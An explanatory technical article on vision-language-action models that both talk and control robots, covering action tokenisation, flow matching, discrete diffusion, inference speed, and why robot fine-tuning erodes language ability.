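# Multimodal language models that both converse and control embodied agents: design choices and risks

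## What a model that talks and acts is

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements for a body. The body can be a robot arm, a car, a drone or a character in a simulation, and any system that acts through a body is an embodied agent. Engineers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Some VLAs lose the ability to answer in text in the process. A combined model is a VLA that keeps this ability, so a person can talk with the same network that controls the body.

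Models that both talk and control a robot have the problems of chatbots and of robots, plus a few of their own. Training a model to control movement can make it worse at conversation. The system also needs a way to select between speech and movement at each moment. What the model says may not match what the robot does, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in conversation may still carry it out when given it as a task.

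### From predicting words to predicting movements

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the language model that Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, adapted for robots, the vocabulary holds 256,000 of them. Next-token training goes like this: the network receives a text up to some point and assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and the training procedure then nudges the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The probability of a whole text of $L$ tokens is the product of these steps:

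$$p(w_1,\dots,w_L)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}p(w_l\mid w_1,\dots,w_{l-1})$$

A language model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. A vision-language model (VLM) also needs an encoder that turns an image into a series of vectors the same size as those that represent words, so the network can process images and words as one sequence.

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained network further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. When engineers fine-tune a VLM into a VLA, the large pretrained network inside the VLA is called the backbone.

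Roboticists have their own word for what the finished model does. A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes, and what somebody has told it, to its next action. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as

$$\pi(A_t\mid o_t),\qquad o_t=[I_t,\ell_t,q_t]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for the robot's sense of its own position. $A_t$ is an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the policy predicts at once. Like the language model's formula, this one gives a probability for the next output given what came before, which is a large part of why one network can do both jobs. But this standard definition of a robot policy includes language only as an input, and a combined model also needs language as an output.

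Vision-language-action models learn mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control, a computer records the images and commands, and the network learns to predict those commands. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a reward. Imitation needs only demonstrations, which helps when nobody can write down a good reward for a task such as tidying a drawer.

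Control frequency is the number of new commands a robot gets per second, measured in hertz (Hz). The newsletter Understanding AI puts the ideal at about 50 Hz, which is far faster than a large network can compute commands one at a time. Computing them in chunks makes that rate possible. According to Kadam and Parsa, π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion weights (or parameters) from the start-up Physical Intelligence, needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk and can control a robot at up to 50 Hz. However, a robot partway through a chunk is acting on an image and an instruction that are already slightly old.

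### Three things that conversing can mean

A woman might ask a kitchen robot what is in the drawer by the sink, and it answers that it holds cutlery. She then tells the robot to put away the knife on the counter. The robot picks up the knife and starts towards the drawer, but she interrupts halfway and tells it to wait because the knife is dirty.

Her question calls for the simplest kind of conversation, answering questions about the scene. This is close to what a VLM already does, and no movement depends on the reply. Some questions are specific to robots, though. Driess and colleagues tested whether their model could determine from an image if a given action was possible and if an attempted one had succeeded. One 12-billion-parameter version had F1 scores of 0.87 on the first task and 0.91 on the second. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

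Every VLA accepts an instruction at the start of a task, but to take a correction it must also listen while the arm is moving and interpret the words in light of what the robot is already doing. For example, "that one" might mean the knife in its gripper. *VITA-E* (2025), a paper on a humanoid robot that listens and speaks as it works, describes existing VLAs as often too rigid to see, hear, speak and act at the same time or to handle interruptions. A few systems, such as Hi Robot (2025), do accept corrections during a task.

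A model may also speak without being asked, to state a plan, ask a question or report something. The kitchen robot might ask which drawer she means, or mention that the drawer has jammed. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar early example, a version of the RT-2 model trained to write a short plan before each movement. Given the instruction "Bring me a drink", it wrote a plan to pick up a can of 7up, then output the movement. This is volunteering only in a weak sense, because the model wrote a plan before every movement whether or not a listener needed one. It is harder for a model to recognize when speaking would be useful and stay quiet otherwise.

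Published tests of conversation mostly cover a narrow form of question answering, with one image, one question and one reference answer. *Robo2VLM*, a large benchmark made from recordings of robots at work, has this form. So does the set of 200 question-answer pairs in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (2026), which researchers collected with a humanoid robot in a laboratory, though it covers gestures and the presence of people as well as objects. Researchers usually score RoboVQA, another such benchmark, with BLEU, which counts how many words an answer shares with the reference. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) reports RoboVQA scores of 62.4 for the robot model ThinkVLA and 32.2 for GPT-4V, OpenAI's general-purpose VLM of 2023. Some of that gap probably reflects phrasing, since a correct answer gets a low BLEU score if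 its wording differs from the reference.

Tests of VLAs as robots hardly cover conversation. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026) defines a VLA benchmark as a dataset for assessing how well a model performs and generalises on a robot. The seven benchmarks that Kadam and Parsa list as the most used are all collections of tasks to complete, with language supplying the instructions. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) also rewords the instruction without changing its meaning, which tests how models handle paraphrase but not dialogue. The instruction may also matter less than the scores suggest. When researchers altered the scenes of LIBERO, the most widely reported of these benchmarks, many models largely ignored the instruction, presumably because they could infer the task from the picture alone.

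A model's question-answering scores don't reliably predict how well it will control a robot. *VLM4VLA* (2026) turned a range of VLMs into VLAs and compared their question-answering scores with their success at robot tasks. The two rose together in CALVIN, a simulated test of long chains of tasks, but showed no apparent relation in LIBERO or in Simpler, another simulated test. Developers who want to know whether a combined model both talks and acts well therefore have to test both, and the standard benchmarks offer few tests of interruptions or unprompted speech.

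### From Gato to the models of late 2026

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, May 2022) presented an early example of one network handling many kinds of task. Gato, a DeepMind model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks and used a single set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Control data made up 85.3% of its training mixture, and text and images made up the other 14.7%. Gato was also better at control than at dialogue. It reached more than half of the expert's score on over 450 of its tasks. Its dialogue, which Reed and colleagues call rudimentary, appears only in hand-picked samples, and they note that the replies were often superficial or factually wrong.

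Gato used the same weights to talk and act, but it is less clear whether what it learned from text and images helped it act. Reed and colleagues trained a smaller version on text and images alone, then fine-tuned it on new control tasks. The earlier training helped in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples and the images look fairly natural. On two tasks without images, it made no difference or did harm, and on an Atari boxing game, a network trained from scratch seemed to do better.

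PaLM-E, from Google in March 2023, took the opposite approach, with far more language and no direct control of the body. The largest version has 562 billion parameters, and all of its output is text. That text is either an answer to a question or the next step of a plan, which a second, smaller model carries out. For a spilled drink, the plan is to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it over and put it down. In a tabletop experiment, PaLM-E wrote one step per second while the smaller model sent out five movements per second.

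Driess and colleagues found better evidence that knowledge carries over. In a simulated stacking environment with only 320 training examples for each of two planning tasks, adding data from other robots and from general image-and-text sources raised success on one task from 30.6% to 74.1%. They added the web data and the other robots' data together, so the gain can't be attributed to language alone.

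RT-2 followed in July 2023 and removed the second model. Brohan and colleagues took PaLM-E and another VLM, PaLI-X, and trained them to output movements as strings of tokens, just as they output words. They called the result a vision-language-action model, a name still in use. The demonstrations came from 13 robots that spent 17 months in an office kitchen, picking things up, opening drawers and putting things in them. RT-2 did about as well on familiar tasks as its predecessor RT-1, a network with only 35 million parameters, and succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. It was slow, with the largest version producing 1 to 3 actions a second. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and later co-founded Physical Intelligence, has called one of its best-known feats "totally unimpressive" as a piece of robotics. The paper's roughly 6,000 trials tested control,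 not how well RT-2 could still converse.

Over the next three years, most work went into better movement. Kadam and Parsa describe open models from 2024, including OpenVLA, which had 7 billion parameters and outperformed a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2. In 2025 Physical Intelligence's π0.5 cleaned homes it had never been in, and in 2026 Qwen-VLA handled both grasping and navigation. VLAs now steer legged robots, drones, cars and humanoids, and the newsletter Construction Physics lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use them. Talking has received less attention. Of the 22 VLAs that Kadam and Parsa compare in detail, ten predict something besides actions, and for some of those the extra output is an image rather than text. *InstructVLA* (2025) is one of the attempts to keep both abilities, using a single VLM to produce text answers and drive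 the movements.

Vision-language-action models may not remain the main approach. World-action models are built from video-generating networks and predict both the robot's movement and what its camera will see next. Google's Gemini 4 models, announced in late 2026, control robot arms by writing and running code, though Google has published no details of the method.

### Why builders want both in one model

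In the RT-2 paper, Brohan and colleagues argue that a robot should learn what things like strawberries or celebrities look like from the web, because language models and VLMs learn from billions of words and pictures, and robot recordings are unlikely to reach that amount soon. In the best-known example, somebody asked RT-2 to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, and the arm took it to her photograph on the counter, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. A 5-billion-parameter version trained without web data performed very poorly. Web training did not teach RT-2 new motions, but it let the robot apply the skills it had learned from kitchen recordings to new things.

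This is a strong reason to start from a VLM but a weaker reason to keep the finished robot talking, because a builder could in principle keep the knowledge about strawberries and drop the ability to chat about them. The case for keeping speech depends more on the people around the robot.

Ma and colleagues point out that people find it easier to instruct a robot in words than in any other form. For control tasks, Reed and colleagues instead normally prompted Gato with a recording of the task being done correctly. A model that also converses could use the earlier conversation to interpret an instruction. The woman in the kitchen has just heard that the drawer by the sink holds cutlery, so when she says "put the knife away", the model could work out that she means that drawer. But having the same network talk and act isn't enough for this. Kadam and Parsa observe that most VLAs work only from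 the current moment, and such a model would have no record of the question about the drawer when she gave the order.

Builders also want reasons that people can read. A line of text such as "put the knife in the drawer" gives a bystander a chance to object before the arm has gone far. Writing the text may also improve the movement. Brohan and colleagues saw RT-2 handle more complicated requests when it wrote a plan first, though they report this only from watching examples. A later method trained OpenVLA to write out plans, subtasks and object positions before acting, which raised its success rate by 28 percentage points with no additional robot data. This is good evidence that the text helps the robot succeed, but it doesn't establish that the text is a true account of why the arm moved, which is what the bystander would be relying on.

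Larger networks tend to hold more knowledge and talk better, but they take longer to produce each action. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a real arm in real time. RT-2 ran on a cluster of processors in a data centre and sent its commands to the robot over a network. Most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

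## How one network outputs both words and movements

A language model produces tokens, while a motor needs numbers such as angles and distances. Engineers can turn movements into tokens, as in RT-2, or attach extra weights that output the numbers directly. The choice affects how finely and quickly the robot moves, and whether the same network can still produce a sentence.

### Binning: one token for each slice of a movement

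In binning, engineers divide the range of each dimension of a movement, such as the gripper's sideways motion, into 256 equal slices and give each slice a token. Brohan and colleagues described each RT-2 action with eight whole numbers. Three give the change in the gripper's position, three give the change in its rotation, one gives how far it extends, and one signals that the task is over.

If the sideways motion ranges from −5 cm to +5 cm, each of the 256 bins is 10/256 cm wide, or about 0.39 mm. A movement of +1.2 cm is 6.2 cm above the bottom of the range, which is 158.72 bin widths, so it falls into bin 158 (counting from zero). If the robot's software reads that token as the middle of the bin, the arm moves 1.191 cm, which is less than 0.1 mm off. The error within the range never exceeds half a bin, about 0.2 mm. With a range of one metre and the same number of bins, it could reach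 about 2 mm.

RT-2's bins spanned the range from the smallest recorded movement to the largest, so a few extreme movements could make every bin coarser. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a range that covers only the middle 98% of recorded values, which keeps the bins narrow but leaves the robot unable to reproduce the most extreme movements.

Each bin also needs a token in the model's vocabulary. PaLI-X, one of the VLMs behind RT-2, already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so bin 158 could use the token "158". PaLM-E had no such tokens, so Brohan and colleagues overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. OpenVLA also overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in its language model, Llama 2, because the vocabulary had only 100 spare tokens. Training then works as it does for text, with an image and a question about what the robot should do as input and action tokens as output.

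This method is slow because it needs so many tokens. At one token per dimension, seven dimensions at 50 Hz take 350 tokens for each second of movement, and two arms take 700. OpenVLA produces about 6 actions, or 42 tokens, a second on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, it would take more than eight seconds to generate one second of 50 Hz movement for one arm.

Binned tokens are also hard to learn from at high sampling frequencies. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to draw a smooth curve through four points, varying the number of steps per curve from 25 to 800. The curves stayed the same, but the error rose steeply with the number of steps, until the network just repeated the first value.

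Next-token training teaches a model less about movement when binned positions are recorded at shorter time steps. If a gripper crosses its 10 cm range in one second and each token records which bin its position falls in, the gripper moves 51 bins between tokens at 5 Hz but only 5 at 50 Hz. As the time steps get shorter, repeating the previous token becomes a better guess, which leaves less error for training to correct. On real robots, policies that Pertsch and colleagues trained on binned tokens made no progress at clearing a table at 20 Hz or folding T-shirts at 50 Hz.

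### FAST: compressing a second of movement

Pertsch and colleagues proposed compressing the movement before the network sees it, much as JPEG compresses a photograph. Their method, FAST, usually works on one second of movement at a time. It first rescales each dimension so that nearly all values lie between −1 and 1. Then it applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes a curve as a sum of waves, from a flat line ($k=0$) to rapid wiggles. For a chunk of $H$ steps with values $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$, the strength of wave $k$ is

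$$C_k=s_k\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}a_t\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\left(t+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right)$$

where $s_k$ is a fixed scaling factor ($\sqrt{1/H}$ for the flat line and $\sqrt{2/H}$ for the rest, in the usual version).

For example, a steady sweep in four steps, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, has coefficients of about 0.80, −0.45, 0 and −0.03. FAST multiplies these by 10 and rounds them to 8, −4, 0 and 0, which leaves only two nonzero numbers. Undoing the scaling and the transform gives 0.14, 0.29, 0.51 and 0.66. These values are close to the originals but not identical because of the rounding, which is the only operation in FAST that loses information. In a real chunk of 50 steps, each rounding error is spread more thinly.

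Smooth movements leave mostly zeros after rounding. FAST lines up the numbers from all dimensions, slowest waves first, and shortens the list with byte-pair encoding, which language models also use for text. This method gives each frequent pair of neighbouring symbols its own token and repeats the process until it has a vocabulary of 1,024. Long runs of zeros shrink to a few tokens. When Pertsch and colleagues left out byte-pair encoding, the policies did worse, though still better than with binning.

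At 5 Hz, FAST only reduces the number of tokens per second of movement from 35 to 20. For two arms folding shirts at 50 Hz, it reduces the number from 700 to 53, with about the same loss of accuracy as binning. FAST needs around 30 tokens per arm per second almost regardless of the control frequency, which suggests that the count depends on how complicated the movement is rather than how often the robot samples it.

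The network also learns well from these tokens. In the toy problem, the error stayed low for every number of steps tested. Pertsch and colleagues then trained π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens, on the same 10,000 hours of robot data as the original. It performed as well as the original and took a fifth of the computing time to train.

Some later methods train a neural network to do the compression. *FASTer* (2025) describes one such method, along with a way for the model to output action tokens in blocks instead of one at a time. *ActionPiece* (2026) adds a training signal intended to make neighbouring codes stand for similar movements. Other researchers have left the model's vocabulary unchanged. VLA-0 outputs its actions as plain numbers, and VLM2VLA outputs them as ordinary sentences.

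### Flow matching: turning noise into a movement

A network can also output numbers without any tokens. The most direct way is regression, where the last layer outputs the values of the movement. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that does this. A small network replaces the layer that scores tokens and predicts a whole chunk of movements at once. Kadam and Parsa report that the full set of changes raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%.

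Regression outputs a single movement for each situation, which is a problem when people demonstrated the task in different ways. If half of them steered left around a cup and half steered right, a network that minimises its average error can steer between the two, straight towards the cup. Binning avoids this because the network can give both "left" and "right" a high probability and then pick one. Flow matching also allows for several good movements, without bins.

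In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used flow matching for their robot model. To a VLM with 3 billion parameters, they added an action expert, a smaller set of 300 million weights that handles only the robot's state and movements. Unlike the VLM's weights, the expert's start from random values.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, set out the training as follows. The software takes a recorded action chunk $a$, draws random noise $\omega$ of the same size and a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

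$$a^{\tau,\omega}=\tau a+(1-\tau)\omega$$

At $\tau=0$ the result is pure noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the recorded movement. The expert receives this mixture along with the backbone's representation of the images and the instruction. It learns to predict $\omega-a$, the direction from the movement back to the noise, by minimising

$$\left\|\,\omega-a-f(a^{\tau,\omega})\,\right\|^2$$

where $f$ is the expert's prediction.

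In one dimension, let the recorded movement be $a=2$, the noise $\omega=-1$ and $\tau=0.5$. The mixture is $0.5\cdot 2+0.5\cdot(-1)=0.5$, and the target is $-1-2=-3$. The target points from the movement towards the noise, so we recover the movement by subtracting $1-\tau=0.5$ times the target from the mixture, which gives $0.5-0.5\cdot(-3)=2$.

When the robot is working, there is no recording to mix in, so the software starts with fresh noise and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the expert's prediction. π0 does this in ten steps. With perfect predictions in this example, the value would climb from −1 to −0.7, then −0.4, and so on up to 2.

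In practice, the predicted direction changes along the way, because a very noisy starting value is compatible with many movements and the expert learns the average direction towards them. As the value moves, fewer movements remain plausible and the direction becomes clearer. If steering left around the cup is −2 and steering right is +2, a well-trained expert moves noise below zero to −2 and noise above zero to +2, so the robot goes around one side or the other.

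The sign of the training target differs between papers. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train on $a-\omega$ and add the prediction at each step, which gives the same result. Black and colleagues print the target as $\omega-a$ but also add the prediction, which would lead away from the movement, so this is presumably a notation error.

The ten steps take little time because the large backbone runs only once per chunk. π0 needs 14 milliseconds to encode three camera images, 32 for the backbone to process them with the instruction, and 27 for all ten steps of the expert, which reuses the backbone's stored results. Newer systems need fewer steps. ScaleVLA takes four, and *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 that takes one. This version starts from the last ten commands the robot carried out instead of from noise,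 presumably because the next movement is usually similar to the last.

### Discrete diffusion: filling in the blanks

Discrete diffusion still produces tokens, but not from left to right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMaDA-VLA*, built an 8-billion-parameter model with one vocabulary for text, images and movements. It divides each movement dimension into 256 bins, as OpenVLA does. The model's input begins with the current camera image and the instruction, followed by two sections for the model to fill in, one for an image of the scene after the movement and one for the movement itself.

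During training, the software hides a random share of the tokens in those two stretches behind a mask symbol, and the network learns to restore them. If $x$ is the full sequence, $x^{(s)}$ the version with masks and $N_s$ the number of masks, training minimises the average of

$$-\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log\pi(x_i\mid x^{(s)})$$

This is the same kind of score as in next-token training, except that the network can use visible tokens on both sides of a gap in the same picture or movement.

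On the robot, the picture tokens and movement tokens all start masked. The network guesses every token at once, and the software keeps the guesses with the highest confidence and masks the rest again. This repeats with fewer masks each time until none remain after 24 rounds. Because the picture and the movement are generated together, a half-finished picture can influence the movement.

The picture seems to help. In CALVIN, a version of the model without robot pretraining completed an average of 4.56 of the five subtasks in each chain. The average was 4.08 without the picture and 4.38 when the model finished the picture before starting the movement. Liu and colleagues also argue that the dimensions of an action have no natural order, so writing them from left to right makes errors likely to build up. Their results support this only weakly, since the left-to-right attention of ordinary language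 models lowered the average only from 4.56 to 4.49.

With robot pretraining, MMaDA-VLA succeeded in 98.0% of LIBERO trials. On a real arm, its success rate on four tasks ranged from 83% to 93%, with 30 trials per task. *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* also puts images, words and movements into one stream of tokens, but generates them in the usual order. It reports 95.5% on LIBERO.

### Speed and precision compared

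| Format | Model | Reported time | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | OpenVLA | about 170 ms per action | one RTX 4090 | *OpenVLA* |
| Compressed tokens | π0-FAST | about 750 ms per one-second chunk | one RTX 4090 | Pertsch and colleagues |
| Flow matching | π0 | 73 ms per 50-action chunk | one RTX 4090 | Black and colleagues |
| Flow matching | ScaleVLA | 216 ms per chunk (median) | four H200s | Yu and colleagues |
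| Regression | OpenVLA-OFT | 110 ms per chunk | one A100 | Kadam and Parsa |
| Discrete diffusion | MMaDA-VLA | 1.4 s per prediction | one A100 | Liu and colleagues |

Kadam and Parsa warn against ranking speeds measured on different hardware, but the first three rows all come from the same type of graphics card. The fairest comparison is between π0 and π0-FAST, which share a backbone. Driess and colleagues give their speeds as 10 Hz and 1.3 Hz. These figures count new chunks per second, not motor commands, and they correspond to about 100 and 750 milliseconds per chunk. (The 73 milliseconds in the table are Black and colleagues' own measurement of π0.)

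π0-FAST is slower mainly because it writes 30 to 60 tokens in sequence, and each one requires a pass through a language model with 2 billion parameters. That works out at roughly 12 to 25 milliseconds per token. A step of π0's expert takes less than 3 milliseconds, and there are only ten of them.

The effect of the delay depends on the task. Pertsch and colleagues did not find that it hurt a robot arm's performance on stationary objects, although it made their tests much slower. In later experiments at the same company, Driess and colleagues found that π0-FAST took twice as long as their own model to clear a table and often failed to open a kitchen drawer, which requires precision. Driess and colleagues attribute mismatches between the model's predictions and the robot's motion to slow inference, but rounding in the tokens could also have contributed.

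Simulation results suggest a cause besides delay. On LIBERO's long tasks, π0-FAST succeeded in 60.2% of trials and π0 in 85.2%, even though a simulator normally waits while the model computes. Tokens themselves don't seem to be the problem. MMaDA-VLA cuts movements into 256 bins and averages 98.0% on LIBERO, so bins that fine are evidently good enough for these tasks. OpenVLA uses the same bins and averages 76.5%, but the two models differ in their backbones, training data and use of chunks, any of which could explain the gap. Flow matching doesn't use bins, but its movements are only as accurate as the expert's predictions.

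Flow matching can also work with a very large backbone. Yu and colleagues attached an action expert to a VLM with 552 billion parameters and compared it with a 2-billion-parameter version. The time per chunk less than doubled, from 115 to 216 milliseconds, because the large VLM uses only part of its weights for each token and runs once per chunk. On a real robot, the larger system took 384 milliseconds per chunk, including the network connection. Discrete diffusion is still slower. In one benchmark, MMaDA-VLA originally took 2.0 seconds to predict ten actions, and storing intermediate results reduced this to 1.4 seconds.

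### What each format means for conversation

With a shared vocabulary, a model can alternate between sentences and movements in one stream of tokens. Each part can depend on what came before, so a robot could in principle move and then describe the movement with its action tokens still in context. The builders need only a rule for which kind of token may come next. Brohan and colleagues restricted RT-2 to action tokens when the prompt was a robot task and allowed the whole vocabulary when it was an ordinary question.

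A shared vocabulary alone does not make a model conversational. OpenVLA could output any Llama token, but its training scored only action tokens, so it did not reward the model for keeping its ability to converse. MMaDA-VLA has text in its vocabulary but uses text only as input. To make it reply, its developers would have to add replies to the parts of the sequence the model fills in and decide how many blanks to leave for each.

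A network that outputs words and movements in one stream also can't generate both at once. At π0-FAST's speed, a 25-token reply would take between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, and the network could not start on the next movement until the reply was finished. A robot with part of a chunk left could keep executing it during that time. The same weights also have to produce both words and movements. In the PaLI-X version of RT-2, the token "158" is a number in conversation and a distance in a robot task, and only the context distinguishes the two.

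A model that outputs movements by regression may be unable to converse. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, replaces the layer that would have produced words, so it cannot write text.

An action expert leaves that layer in place and generates the fast movements. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a model of the same name with a 4-billion-parameter backbone that writes a short description of the next subtask and an 860-million-parameter expert that produces movements at 50 Hz. The backbone writes text less often than the expert produces movements, so the arm doesn't have to wait for a new sentence before every chunk of movement. In the π0 design, however, information flows only from the backbone to the expert within a pass. If somebody asks such a robot what it is doing, the network has to answer from its images and text, unless the software also feeds the movement back in.

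Builders have to train both outputs, and this means combining two different scores. *RoboQuest* (2026) gives a simple recipe for π0.5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{subtask}}+10\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$$

The first term is the next-token score for the subtask text, and the second is the flow-matching error for the movement. During training, the expert also receives the correct subtask text, so it learns to produce movements that match it.

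The main drawback is that the expert starts with random weights. Unless the builders prevent it, each training step adjusts the backbone as well as the expert, so the untrained expert's errors can alter backbone weights that already hold knowledge about language. Driess and colleagues found that adding an expert in this way made the robot worse at following spoken or written commands. When they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead. π0-FAST, which has no new expert, followed instructions better. The researchers therefore blocked the expert's corrections from reaching the backbone, and trained the backbone to predict FAST tokens so that it would still learn about movement.

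## Why training on robot data damages conversation

Driess and colleagues blamed π0's trouble with instructions on its untrained action expert, but models without an action expert can lose language ability too. *ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared several robot models on 13 language benchmarks. OpenVLA, which outputs movements as tokens, scored zero on all of them. This is a case of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains further on different data.

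### How much language the models lose

Zhou and colleagues trained one architecture, DiffusionVLA, in three ways to find out how the training data affects the damage. DiffusionVLA builds on the VLM Qwen2-VL. It writes text one token at a time and generates movements from noise, much as flow matching does. The first version trained only on robot demonstrations. The second trained on demonstrations with templated reasoning added. The third trained on three parts robot data to one part image-text data, using 54,000 random image-text pairs from the LLaVA dataset.

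The robot-only version scored zero on all six language benchmarks and gave only incoherent answers to questions. Adding the reasoning lines raised the scores above zero, although the lines were repetitive. The version with image-text pairs stayed closest to the original Qwen2-VL. But in 112 trials across five real-robot tasks, the version with reasoning succeeded more often than the robot-only one, while mixing in image-text pairs sharply lowered success.

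Scores that Zhou and colleagues report for existing models fit this pattern. ECoT is the version of OpenVLA that writes a plan first.

| Model | Robot training | MMMU (exam questions) | MMStar (visual reasoning) | TextVQA (reading text in photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | none | 41.1 | 48.0 | 79.7 |
| DiffusionVLA | with reasoning | 17.2 | 21.1 | 7.5 |
| ECoT | with reasoning | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
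| OpenVLA | robot data only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MMStar questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. A zero therefore probably means that the model no longer produces anything the scoring software can read as an answer, and DiffusionVLA's 21.1 could come from guessing in the right format. Its 7.5 on TextVQA is stronger evidence of ability, though lower, because the model has to write out words from a photo. The reasoning lines do seem to preserve some real ability, but less than the jump from zero suggests.

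In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tracked the decline during training by fine-tuning two newer VLMs, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and testing them on four benchmarks of general visual understanding. After robot-only training, the larger model, Qwen3-VL, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Guessing would give about 50%, so here too the model had most likely stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to recognise the objects.

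In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu and colleagues also tried mixing general question-answering data with robot data at 1:1, but the scores still fell steeply as training went on. They conclude that mixing reduces the damage without removing its cause. Zhou and colleagues got better results with a smaller share of general data, so the ratio can't explain the difference. The two teams used different backbones, robot data and general data. The length of training may also matter, since Yu and colleagues' scores kept falling with more steps.

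Published robot models show the damage too. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) tested two VLAs from Physical Intelligence against PaliGemma, the VLM both were built on. On VQAv2, a benchmark of everyday questions about photos, PaliGemma scored 53.8, π0-FAST 9.9 and π0.5 8.2. When asked to describe a scene, π0.5 produced relevant fragments such as "Kitchen pan" but no coherent description.

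The π0.5 result is surprising because the model's developers had included language tasks in its training. The version that Aissi and colleagues tested does well on LIBERO, so it had presumably received further training on robot data alone. *PriorVLA* (2026) gives examples of the damage this can do. A pretrained VLA described scenes, counted objects and suggested subtasks sensibly, but its answers were unreadable after full fine-tuning on a new robot task. A developer who releases a VLA that can talk therefore can't assume it will still talk after a customer adapts it.

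### What causes the damage

One explanation is that robot data is too different from web data. A VLM learns from varied pictures and text, while robot data repeats similar scenes and short instructions, and the correct output is always a movement. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes *VLM2VLA*, which writes movements as ordinary sentences to try to close this gap. The three-way comparison in *ChatVLA* is good evidence for some kind of mismatch, because only the data changed, yet the language scores ranged from zero to fairly close to the original VLM's.

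The training objective may also affect how much damage robot data does. *LangForce* (2026) describes a baseline built on Qwen3-VL that could no longer converse, even when the prompt contained only text. A model trained with a different objective, designed to make its movements depend on the instruction, could still converse. It also succeeded more often in SimplerEnv (66.5% versus 55.2%). The evidence about conversation is weaker than a benchmark score because it consists of sample dialogues. If the finding holds, robot training does less harm when the model needs language to predict the movement. When the model can guess the task from the picture, training does little to keep its representation of the words intact.

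The untrained action expert may also contribute to the damage. Each training step computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every weight to reduce the error. *AEGIS* (2026) splits the gradients from question answering and flow matching into independent directions and measures how much of their strength lies in the 20 largest. The share was about 38% for question answering and over 92% for flow matching. According to this account, flow matching changes the backbone sharply in a few directions and disrupts weights that language relies on.

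Even when each gradient is concentrated in a few directions, the total change in the weights can be spread over many. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from π0.5's and decomposed the difference into directions in a similar way. When they kept only the 16 largest directions in each layer, the robot failed every LIBERO trial. With 256 directions it succeeded in 64% of trials, and with 1,024 it succeeded in more than 90%. The gradients may point in different directions from step to step, so that robot training eventually changes the backbone along many of them.

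The gradient measurements also don't show that the expert's random starting weights cause the language loss, since flow matching might produce concentrated gradients even with a well-trained expert. π0-FAST and OpenVLA have no expert, yet they lost most or all of their language ability. An untrained expert may well make the loss worse, as Driess and colleagues argue, but it can't be the only cause. A cleaner test would train the same VLM twice on the same data, once with a random expert and once with one already trained to produce robot actions, and compare how much language ability remained.

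The remaining explanation is that the two tasks compete for shared weights and damage each other when one network trains on both. Zhou and colleagues call this task interference. Unlike forgetting, it can occur while the model is still practising both tasks. Their evidence is that robot success dropped when they added image-text pairs. But the drop may have a simpler cause, because a quarter of the examples in a 3:1 mix contain no movement. Unless the training run was longer to compensate, the model had less practice with the robot.

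Control does seem to require changes to the backbone. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), researchers froze the VLM and trained only a small action head on top of it, and success stayed between 0% and 2% on every benchmark. So a network with a simple head can't just leave the language weights alone and learn to move. (A larger expert might extract more from a frozen VLM.)

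Even so, the same weights may be able to serve both purposes. Aissi and colleagues blended the weights of PaliGemma and π0.5, choosing separately for each direction of change how much of it to keep. The blend had no more backbone weights than either parent, but it scored 48.7 on VQAv2 and succeeded in about 90% of LIBERO trials, close to π0.5's rate. At least for these fairly simple simulated tasks, a 3-billion-parameter backbone can support both abilities, but ordinary robot training doesn't find weights that do.

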